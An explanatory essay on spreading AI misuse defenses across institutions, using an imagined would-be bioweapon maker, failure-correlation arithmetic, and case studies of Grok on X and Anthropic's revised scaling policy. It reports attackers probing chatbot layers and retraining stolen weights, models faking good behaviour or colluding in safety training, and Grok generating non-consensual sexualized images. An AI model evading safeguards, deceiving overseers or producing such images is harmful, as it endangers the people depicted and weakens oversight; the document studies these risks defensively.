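# Dividing Defenses Against AI Misuse Among Independent Institutions

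## What does it mean to divide misuse defenses among institutions?

AI misuse occurs when a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, such as by making a weapon or attacking a computer network. Different institutions maintain the defenses against it. AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Companies that make DNA to order check what their customers buy. Online platforms delete posts and close accounts, and governments write criminal law, issue licenses and investigate. A gatekeeper is any organization that can block a request, purchase, release or transaction, and a layer is any defense that a would-be misuser must get past.

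Stacking layers of defense is called defense in depth. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of researchers, defines it as multiple independent and overlapping layers, so that if one fails, the others still work. The report compares this to preventing infectious disease: vaccines, masks and hand-washing each let some infections through, but together they let through far fewer. The usual picture is a row of Swiss cheese slices, with the solid part of one slice covering a hole in another.

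That definition doesn't require more than one organization. The same report gives the example of a single AI system with four layers, all under one owner: a safety-trained model, a filter on what users type, a filter on what the model answers and a monitor on the content. But the report also counts controls far from the model, such as those on the materials for a biological attack, which other organizations run. Many people who work on AI and biological security believe this difference in ownership matters, because layers in separate institutions fail together less often than layers inside one firm.

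### One attempt, from the first question onward

Carr, an imaginary man who studied some biology at university, wants to make a dangerous biological agent. He starts by asking a chatbot for help.

The chatbot's developer can restrict Carr in several ways. It has trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers, separate programs that read his messages and the model's replies, can halt an exchange that the model would have continued. Staff can review the pattern of his conversations and ban his account, and for some models the company may vet users before giving them access. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened such protections on new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. These protections apply only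 within the developer's service. The developer does not see what Carr buys and has no say over the people who sell to him.

Making a pathogen takes more than advice, and how much advice from AI models helps is still disputed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two studies with different results. In a randomized trial with 153 participants, access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of biological tasks done on a computer, novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Still, the difference between the results explains why so much of the defense is at the step where someone turns a design into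 a physical thing.

For Carr that place is an order for synthetic DNA. Gammack, who heads the synthesis company Ansa Biotechnologies, describes the check in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The company compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill, delay or refuse the order. The company knows the sequence and the buyer but nothing about the conversation with the chatbot.

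Carr also goes online to look for equipment and for people who might advise him. A marketplace can take down a listing or bar a buyer, a forum can delete a thread and close an account, and either can report what it has seen to the police. The literature is unclear about the role of platforms, though. Chan and colleagues assign duties to eight kinds of actor, including AI developers, cloud-computing providers, research funders and public-health agencies, but not online platforms. They do include the makers of benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, and want screening built into the device itself.

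The government has powers that none of these companies has. It can make Carr's project a crime, require a license for work with dangerous agents, search his premises and arrest him. An investigator can also compare the chat logs, the DNA order and the forum posts, though usually only after somebody has raised an alarm. Enforcing a licensing rule takes the same kind of investigation. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security*, a legal briefing, cites a laboratory in California that held infectious agents and laboratory mice without the required license or any biosafety oversight until it was discovered. International law is weaker still. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological weapons but, as Chan and colleagues point out, has no verification protocol.

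If no one catches Carr, public-health agencies can still detect an outbreak, trace contacts and hand out stockpiled medicines. These measures limit the damage but don't prevent the attack.

### Who holds each layer at the end of 2026

| Layer | Holder | Power | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, classifiers, account bans | AI developers | Refuse, block, close the account | Mostly voluntary, with some legal duties to test, disclose and report |
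| Access to rented computing | Cloud providers | Vet customers, cut off service | Mostly voluntary |
| Checks on DNA orders and buyers | Synthesis companies, makers of benchtop machines | Delay, refuse, report | In the United States, only for purchases by recipients of federal life-science funding, and in full only from October 2027 |
| Removal of posts and listings | Online platforms | Delete, bar, report | Mainly the platform's own terms, alongside general law on illegal content |
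| Criminal law, licensing, investigation | Governments | Search, prosecute, punish | Yes |
| Detection of and response to outbreaks | Public-health agencies | Limit the harm | A public duty, with uneven funding |

The law requires few of these defenses, and the requirements are new. Most of what AI developers do is based on their own safety frameworks, documents in which a company describes how it will test its models and what it will do if they become dangerous. Laws in the European Union and California also require testing, disclosure or incident reporting, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside assessment of whether companies follow their frameworks remains limited and that no standardized external audit exists.

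*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces a move in the United States from voluntary industry practice toward executive and legislative action on DNA screening, with parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The White House issued its latest policy on November 5, 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that it binds recipients of federal research money. Carr pays with his own money, so the policy doesn't cover him. A supplier that also serves federal grantees may well choose to screen him anyway.

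AI researchers and executives have pressed for DNA screening even though they do not run it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, lists global screening of DNA orders alongside safeguards on the models. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped to organize. The letter can be read as support for dividing the defense, or as a sign that AI companies prefer duties that fall on others, since DNA companies bear most of the cost of screening. Executives of DNA companies signed it too, which counts against the second reading.

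### Three arrangements that share a name

People who talk about dividing defenses may have quite different arrangements in mind.

Different institutions can run different layers of defense. If the developer refuses harmful requests and the DNA company screens orders, Carr has to get past both. Each institution added in this way gives him one more obstacle.

Competing institutions can also run the same layer. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) describes the safeguards of four rival developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Meta claims that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. Carr needs to persuade only one of the four, so a fifth developer adds no obstacle for him, and a careless one weakens the protection the others provide. Gammack makes the same complaint about his own industry, where one provider's failure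 can undermine everyone else and a firm that skips screening may win the order. *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers in China, so an American screening mandate would cover only part of the layer.

An outside body can also check a layer that someone else runs. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, according to a digest in Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. Some evaluators now work inside AI companies. A checker never deals with Carr directly. It can lower the layer's miss rate, the share of harmful attempts that get through, but only if the layer's owner acts on its findings. The US National Institute of Standards and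 Technology (NIST) will have leverage over DNA suppliers, because the new federal policy requires certified suppliers to use a screener that NIST has verified. A reviewer invited by a company has only the leverage that the terms of the invitation provide.

The claim that divided defenses fail together less often applies when different institutions run different layers, so counting firms doesn't test it. Bengio and colleagues found that at least 12 companies had safety frameworks in late 2025, more than double the number a year before. That is good news, but all of these frameworks belong to the same layer.

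### Six respects in which an institution can be independent

Two organizations with separate names and addresses may still depend on each other, or on the same third party. Institutional independence has at least six parts, and an institution can have some of them and lack others:

- ownership: they have no common parent or controlling shareholder;
- money: neither pays the other, and the same customer or funder does not keep both alive;
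- authority: each can say no by its own decision, and neither can overrule the other;
- information: each has its own access to the facts and need not take the other's word for them;
- staff: the same people do not work for both or move back and forth between them;
- method: they look for danger with different tools, lists and assumptions.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium is a mixed case. DNA companies formed it in 2009 to agree on voluntary safeguards, and it is a separate organization from any one of them. But the chair of its board, James Diggans, is also vice president for policy and biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, a maker of synthetic DNA, as his signature on the FAI letter shows. The consortium is therefore separate from Twist as an organization but not independent of it in staff. This overlap isn't improper, since the people who understand screening mostly work for companies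 that do it. But if Twist held a mistaken belief about which orders are safe, the consortium could easily come to share it.

### The claim and its rival

The most demanding version of the claim comes from the nuclear industry. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in Japan, an expert group at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) extended defense in depth from reactor equipment to organizations. IAEA's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017) describes three sub-systems: the industry, the regulator, and the stakeholders, who include workers, the public and parliament. Each should be independent of the others but open to their challenge. The system must not fail because one participant is inattentive or because of a common cause, which is a single fact or event that disables several layers at once.

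A developer's layers of defense all depend on the same executives, the same budget and the same judgment about which requests are dangerous. A rushed launch or a mistaken threat assessment can therefore weaken the refusals, the classifiers and the account reviews together. The DNA company had no part in that launch and has no stake in the developer's release schedule. It examines a sequence rather than a conversation, with different tools and at a later date. Whatever led the developer to miss Carr is then no reason to expect the DNA company to miss him too. So layers of equal quality should fail on the same attempts less often when separate institutions run them. If the failures were fully independent, the chance of passing every layer would be the product of the chances of passing each one. The argument requires only that separate institutions share fewer causes of failure than layers inside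 one institution do, even if some institutions are not excellent or not independent in all six respects.

Fukushima is awkward evidence for dividing defenses among institutions, because Japan's nuclear institutions were already separate. The country had an advanced nuclear industry, an experienced regulator and international peer reviews, including one of its regulatory system in 2007. But the institutions shared a basic assumption that Japanese plants were safe, so they tended not to challenge the level of safety. The IAEA group concluded that they needed more real independence and needed to challenge each other more. A skeptic could conclude from the same facts that separate institutions come to agree whatever their charters require.

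The rival claim is that one accountable organization defends better, and the same document partly supports it. The IAEA group assigns the prime responsibility for safety to the plant's operator, and warns that without the operator's leadership responsibilities become "broadly diffused", so that no single entity feels responsible. In Carr's case, the developer may assume that the DNA company will catch him, while the DNA company assumes that someone would already have noticed a man with dangerous intentions. An organization that held both the chat log and the order could also connect them, which neither company can do alone.

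A single organization can also preserve some independence internally. The IAEA group asks operators to keep a safety unit outside the management chain that runs the plant, with its own reporting line to the chief executive and perhaps, in exceptional cases, to the board. An AI developer could do the same while keeping all its information in-house. But the unit would still answer to the same executives and board as the rest of the company, so it would have the same owners and source of funding.

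Both sides accept that common causes are dangerous and that somebody has to be responsible. They disagree about how often one cause disables several of a firm's layers at once, compared with how often a case like Carr's is missed because each institution relied on another. Chan and colleagues favor coordinated safeguards across many actors over reliance on any single institution, but they base this on where the control points lie, not on a record of failures, which barely exists for AI misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence on how well most society-level defenses work in an AI context, which is why so much of the argument relies on probability theory and on older fields such as banking and nuclear power.

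## How much safer are layers that fail independently?

Suppose Carr has to get past two layers, the chatbot's refusals and the DNA company's check on his order. Let A be the event that the first layer misses his attempt, and B the event that the second layer misses it. P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of these events, which are simply the two miss rates. The layers fail independently if knowing that one of them missed Carr gives no information about whether the other will. The probability that both miss him is then the product:

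P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If two independent layers each miss 10% of attempts, 1% of attempts get past both, and a third such layer reduces that to 0.1%. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

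Most real layers lie somewhere between these extremes, so the general rule has one more term:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

Cov(A, B), the covariance, is how often both layers miss minus how often they would if they were independent. It is positive when the layers tend to miss the same attempts and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. For two layers that each miss 10% of attempts, the covariance can range from −1 to +9 percentage points. At −1, no attempt gets past both layers, while at +9 they miss exactly the same attempts, so the second layer adds no protection.

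Testing each layer separately can't show where in this range a pair lies, because both extremes are compatible with the same two miss rates. Somebody has to run the same attempts through both layers. If two companies own the layers, they have to cooperate to find out how independent the layers are.

### What a shared cause does

Take three layers that each miss 10% of attempts, and suppose that one shared cause, such as a rushed launch, disables all three in 2% of cases. Each layer's total is still 10%, so in the remaining 98% of cases each one misses about 8.2%. The probability that all three miss is

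0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1%, some twenty times the figure for independent layers. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A fourth layer exposed to the same cause would bring the total down only to 2.0%, and no number of further layers could bring it below that.

Suppose that separate institutions run the three layers, and that this reduces the shared cause of failure to 0.2% of cases. About 0.3% of attempts then get past all three layers, one-seventh as many as before, even though no single layer has improved.

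| Arrangement | Shared cause | Each layer misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full independence | none | 10% | 0.1% |
| One owner | 2% | 10% | 2.1% |
| Separate owners | 0.2% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Separate owners, weaker layers | 0.2% | 27% | 2.1% |

Small institutions may have less money and fewer experts than a large AI developer, so their layers may be worse. The last row shows that each layer's miss rate could rise from 10% to about 27% before the divided system did worse than the unified one. This break-even rate is not very sensitive to how well separation works. If separation only halved the shared cause, to 1%, the break-even rate would still be about 23%. The number of layers matters more. With two layers instead of three, and the shared cause at 0.2%, the break-even rate drops to about 16%.

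These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI misuse. They also leave out false alarms, which extra gatekeepers usually add. Still, the arithmetic shows that a defender with several decent layers should often worry more about the weaknesses those layers share than about how good each one is.

### Attempts that are hard for everyone

The product rule could fail even if every shared cause were removed. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for N-version programming in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

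Eckhardt and Lee start from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Translated to misuse, let x be an attempt and let θ(x) be its difficulty: the probability that a layer misses x, if we pick the layer at random from all those that competent people might have built. Two separately built layers both miss that particular attempt with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all attempts gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

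where E stands for the average over attempts and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs from one attempt to another. E[θ] is the ordinary miss rate, so the first term is the product rule and the variance is the covariance term under another name. A variance is never negative. Layers built separately, but in the same general way, therefore do no better on average than the product rule, and they match it only if every attempt is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

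The effect can be very large. Suppose that 90% of attempts are crude, and each layer misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are subtle, and each layer misses 91% of those. Each layer's miss rate is again 10%. But the probability that two layers both miss is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 0.083

or about 8.3%, not 1%. The second layer does so little because the first has already removed the easy cases: 91% of the attempts that reach it are subtle ones. No common owner, supplier or budget links the two layers in this example.

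A shared cause is a special case of the same formula, with θ equal to 1 whenever the cause is present. In practice, new owners can remove a shared supplier or boss, but they can't make a subtle attempt obvious.

For software, Eckhardt and Lee calculated how much varying difficulty might reduce the benefit of adding versions, using a distribution they thought reasonable but had no data to confirm. A majority vote among five versions cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, compared with more than a hundred-thousandfold if the versions failed independently. They also found cases in which adding versions makes a system worse, because on some inputs most versions are wrong and outvote the rest. This doesn't apply to layers that can each block an attempt alone, because an extra layer may be useless but can't let through an attempt that the others would have stopped.

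### Different methods, different blind spots

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that everybody draws on the same pool of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped this assumption. If one layer uses method A and the other uses method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance between the two kinds of difficulty replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Littlewood and Miller showed that different design decisions make different failure behavior likely. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood concludes that two deliberately different components can in theory be more reliable together than two independent ones.

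The example of crude and subtle attempts shows how. Let each layer still miss 91% of its hard attempts and 1% of the rest, but let the hard 10% be different for each layer:

| Attempts that are hard for both layers | Both layers miss |
|---|---|
| 10% (the same ones) | 8.3% |
| 5% | 4.2% |
| 1% (the overlap expected by chance) | 1.0% |
| None | 0.2% |

This is the best theoretical argument for spreading defenses across institutions that do different jobs. If Carr phrases his questions as innocently as a student would, the developer's classifier will have a harder time flagging them, but the DNA sequence he orders will be no better disguised. But if he worked at a respectable laboratory, the developer's account reviewer and the DNA company's customer check might both clear him for that reason, and the two defenses would fail together.

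Engineers have long used this idea. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe aircraft that carry several instruments for estimating speed or altitude, each based on a different physical principle. They also cite Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines and survived 82% of the failures that software caused. The copies had identical faults but rarely reached the same internal state at the same moment. So giving two layers different information can help even when they use the same methods.

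Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used separately written software on its A320 family, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that separation would restrict communication between its software and system engineers, and that this communication was an important protection against mistakes in the requirements.

### Twenty-seven programs

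The best-known test of the independence assumption dates from the mid-1980s. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students write the same program separately, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program, part of a simple anti-missile system, read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from one specification, from which the experimenters had removed ambiguities found in an earlier study, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million simulated inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

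Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 that the product rule predicts from their individual failure rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Distance didn't prevent this. In their preliminary analysis, every fault that programs shared appeared at both universities. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The students made that mistake because they had thought about the geometry in the same incomplete way, not because of the specification.

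*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that groups of three separately written programs failed 0.004% of the time, about a seventeenth as often as a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.0001%, several hundred times lower than the rate for one.

Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who championed N-version programming, and his former students. These critics blamed a casual classroom process for the faults and argued that a rigorous one would have removed most of them. Their own study produced six programs in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults instead of joint failures and had never tested for independence. Programs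 with seemingly unrelated mistakes can fail on the same input, as many of the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, had also found that the programs did not fail independently.

The argument went on for years, and Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still call the correlation of faults debatable. Lyu was one of the original critics. Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger case, partly because their claim was narrow. They concluded that the independence assumption failed for one particular program, and they said explicitly that they were not calling separate versions worthless.

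The 27 students all had the same task and the same specification, so the closest parallel is rival AI developers who each try to make a model refuse the same requests. The failures of an AI developer and a DNA company should overlap less. But the students' failures overlapped even though they were different people working in different places, so separate staff and locations are not enough to infer independence.

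### Shared weaknesses among AI safety techniques

Dung and Mai ask the same question about AI. They judge which of seven conditions would defeat each of seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely. The conditions include a sudden jump in what models can do and a model learning early in training to fake good behavior.

The techniques that are cheapest for companies to adopt share the most weaknesses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the ones they like, is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model does the rating, is vulnerable to the same five and to collusion between the two models. Weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, has the same vulnerabilities as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A company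 that stacked all three would have much less protection than three independent layers would provide.

Other pairs of techniques share fewer failure conditions. In AI debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and alter the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that only one of the seven conditions defeats both techniques, namely that a model generalizes from its safety training in a dangerous way.

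The analysis covers techniques rather than institutions, and most of the techniques are meant for models that misbehave on their own. Its entries are judgments based on the literature, and Dung and Mai call the work exploratory. It therefore can't show that separate institutions fail together less often. It does suggest a limit to how much separate ownership can help, since two companies that train their models the same way would share the weaknesses of that training. Dung and Mai also recommend that researchers often choose a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The break-even figure of 27% rests on the same reasoning.

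### An adversary who looks for the gap

All these averages apply to attempts drawn at random. That is reasonable for radar echoes, but a person who wants to cause harm will look for an attempt on which every layer is weak. Protection against him depends on the worst case, the attempt x for which θ_A(x) × θ_B(x) is largest.

In the example where the same subtle attempts are hard for both layers, an attacker who knows which attempts those are gets through 83% of the time (0.91²), not 8.3%. Adding more layers of the same kind is a poor solution, because ten of them would still let that attacker through 39% of the time. A single layer that missed only 10% of every kind of attempt would be better than all ten, which is a good argument for putting the whole budget into one very strong defense.

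An attacker who can tell when the layers are down can also wait for a shared cause to disable them all at once. If all three are down together for 2% of the year, he has about a week in which none of them can stop him. At 0.2%, he still has more than 17 hours.

But the objection does not apply to layers that use different methods. If no attempt is hard for both layers to catch, the attacker's best choice succeeds with probability 0.91 × 0.01, or about 0.9%. Having different blind spots therefore cuts his chances from 83% to 0.9%, a larger proportional reduction than for random attempts. This benefit depends on whether some attempt is hard for both layers, such as an order from a man with a real laboratory job. A determined attacker will search for such attempts, so defenders need to find them first by testing their layers together.

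It also matters how easily Carr can search each layer for weaknesses. He can rephrase a question to a chatbot hundreds of times for almost no money, at least until someone bans his account. Even a defense that let through only 0.1% of attempts would have a 63% chance of letting through at least one of a thousand independent tries. He can't search the DNA-order layer as easily, because a suspicious order costs money, requires a name and address, and may be reported to the police. One firm that ran both layers would get the same benefit, so it doesn't come from separate ownership.

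Finally, many would-be attackers don't know where the gaps are. The averages may be a fair guide to the risk from someone like Carr, who has a little biology and no inside knowledge, but they are far too optimistic about a well-funded group that can study each layer in advance.

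## Why do one firm's defenses fail together?

At least six things can weaken a developer's refusals, classifiers and account reviews all at once.

A budget cut is the slowest way for a firm's layers of defense to weaken together. If the firm spends less on safety, the teams that train the model to refuse, maintain the classifiers and review accounts all shrink at about the same time, so none can cover for another. An earlier release date weakens them faster. If a rival launches early and the firm brings its own launch forward by two weeks, every layer loses two weeks of testing. The chief executive can also overrule or replace anyone who runs a layer, and staff who know that he dislikes restrictions may loosen their own layer before he asks.

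A single policy change can weaken every layer of defense, because a firm usually has one set of rules on what users may ask for. Trainers follow these rules when deciding which answers to reward, engineers when labeling examples for the classifiers, and reviewers when deciding whom to ban. If a revision drops a type of request from the prohibited list, each layer will work as intended and let those requests through.

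A security breach can remove all the layers. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model on his own computers, where no classifier screens his messages and nobody can close his account. He can also retrain the copy until it stops refusing. A legal order can also weaken the defenses. If a court ordered the firm to stop storing conversations, users would gain privacy, but reviewers could no longer look for patterns and engineers would lose the examples they need to improve the classifiers.

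Separate ownership protects less against legal orders than against the other five, because a law that binds the developer may also bind a DNA company in the same country.

### Grok and X

The best-documented recent case involves sexualized images rather than weapons. Users of the social network X could publicly ask Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to edit photographs of real people. Elon Musk controlled both the developer and the platform.

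X launched an easy image-editing feature on December 29, 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, then sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 65% of the sample was sexualized, which suggests a total of about three million. The center estimated that about 23,000 appeared to show children. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated 1.8 million sexualized images of women. Both totals are estimates, and "sexualized" includes images that the law doesn't prohibit.

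xAI's layers were weak before the launch. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, report that the company at first told staff to skip sexual material when labeling examples, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025 that rule had changed. One worker estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. The team in charge of preventing major harms had two or three people for most of the year, while similar teams at rivals had dozens. This account relies on former employees, some of them anonymous, and on internal documents, and xAI did not answer the reporters' questions.

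According to a former OpenAI researcher cited in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, developers know how to build a filter that checks whether a picture shows a child. Such filters slow the service and sometimes block harmless requests. One source in the article said that Musk had long complained about "over-censoring" and had objected to restrictions on the image generator at a meeting shortly before the surge. Three senior safety employees announced that they were leaving at around the same time. Throughout, xAI's written policy prohibited pornographic likenesses of people and any sexualization of children.

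X's own defenses should have caught what Grok let through. Siddiqui and colleagues report that X's safety staff repeatedly warned management but had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. According to Gold, they also had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. X typically found child sexual abuse material by comparing images with a database of known ones, which can't detect an image Grok has just made. X suspended some accounts and removed some images, but 29% of the sexualized images of children in the center's sample were still accessible on January 15, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

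European law also required X to assess the risks of its own service. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk.

Common ownership explains much of this, but not all. Musk's drive for more users led to looser training, and he also opposed the filters. X's staff sent their warnings to managers who answered to him. But the database would have failed under any owner, because an independent platform using the same technique would have missed the same new images. Not every independent gatekeeper stepped in, either. Apple does not share an owner with X, yet Grok climbed into the top ten free apps in Apple's store while the scandal was in the news.

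### How fast outsiders acted

Government authorities responded within days, mostly by asking questions. According to Gold, India's information technology ministry ordered X to review Grok in the first week. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5, a week after the launch, demanded an explanation by January 9, and opened a formal investigation on January 12 (Ofcom, 2026).

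X limited the feature to paying users on January 9. On January 14 it announced that it would stop users from making images of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever such images are illegal. The geographic limit suggests that X acted because of legal pressure rather than a new view of the harm. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make the images in the Grok app. The block also did not fully work. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, cites reports that on January 15 Grok was still producing images of real people in swimwear in Britain, France and Belgium. In *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*, Gairola (2026) reports that nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok privately, and it continued to make sexualized images even when they warned that the subject had not consented.

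The European Commission also opened an investigation on January 26, and French authorities searched X's Paris offices on February 3 (Branch, 2026, *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*). Thirty-five American attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding, among other things, a way for all X users to control whether Grok can edit their content (D.C. Attorney General, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*).

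Final decisions are taking far longer. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in mid-October, nine months after it began, without a provisional finding. The Commission's case was still pending in December. Oregon and Virginia sued in November. Their central allegation is that executives deliberately removed standard safeguards to win users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). No court has ruled on this. The company has publicly condemned non-consensual sexual images, according to Libnanews' *Grok*.

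Despite its independence, Ofcom also had authority over only part of the problem. Ofcom (2026) explained on February 3 that the Online Safety Act covers what users share with each other, but generally not images that a chatbot makes for one person. It could therefore investigate X, but not illegal images created by the standalone Grok service.

### Anthropic rewrites its commitment to pause

Musk had long objected to Grok's restrictions. Anthropic had made safety commitments voluntarily, so its case is a better test of whether good intentions keep a firm's defenses from failing together from a common cause.

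Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it had to pause development and deployment. The pause backed up all the company's other defenses, because if refusals and classifiers were too weak for a more dangerous model, Anthropic would not build it yet.

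Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). Its main argument against pausing alone was that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, which could make the world less safe (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out a roadmap for safety work, risk reports and a procedure for external review, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

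People disagreed about how serious the change was. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had basically given up hard commitments and would now rely on arguments that it judged reasonable itself, but he gave it credit for admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking the commitment later. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone involved in the policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A critic replied in the post's comments on the forum LessWrong that the old text had read as unconditional and that the move to a conditional policy was "massive".

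The defense seems accurate, but it also supports the case for dividing authority. If a company can revise its commitment at will, outsiders can rely on it only while the company still wants to keep it. The rewrite removed the rule that would have mattered most if every refusal and classifier had proved inadequate, although it did not itself turn any of them off. The company could make that change on its own. Internal boards and trusts may slow such a decision, but they belong to the same company.

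Separate ownership wouldn't remove the competitive pressure that Anthropic cites, because a pause that depended on any one rival developer would be under the same pressure. A regulator with authority over all the developers in a country could order a pause without favoring one of them, although foreign companies might continue developing.

### Dividing functions and adding checks

Anthropic wrote the rule on pausing, decided when it applied and judged whether the company had complied. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French political philosopher Montesquieu warned against combining the powers to make laws, carry them out and judge cases. He argued that a ruler with the first two powers could make tyrannical laws in order to carry them out tyrannically, and that a judge who also made the law would have arbitrary power over people's lives. A company that makes its own rules can also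 change them just when they begin to constrain it, although it differs from a state in that its customers can leave.

James Madison developed the idea in the *Federalist*, a series of essays from 1787 and 1788 defending the proposed American constitution. Opponents complained that the constitution mixed the three powers, for instance by letting the president veto laws. Madison answered in *Federalist* 47 that Montesquieu had admired the British constitution, which also mixed them, since the king could reject laws and the House of Lords was a court of appeal. On Madison's reading, Montesquieu objected only when whoever held the whole power of one branch also held the whole power of another, so giving one branch a partial say in another's work was acceptable. Madison went on to argue that it was necessary, because written boundaries alone won't stop an ambitious legislature.

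Dividing functions gives each body its own job, while adding a check gives one body some power over how another does its job, such as a veto or control of its budget. The AI developer and the DNA company have separate functions but no checks on each other. The DNA company can refuse Carr's order, but it can't make the developer repair a weak classifier. Ofcom has a check on X because it can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Two layers don't need checks between them to fail independently, but they may need checks to keep their miss rates low over the years.

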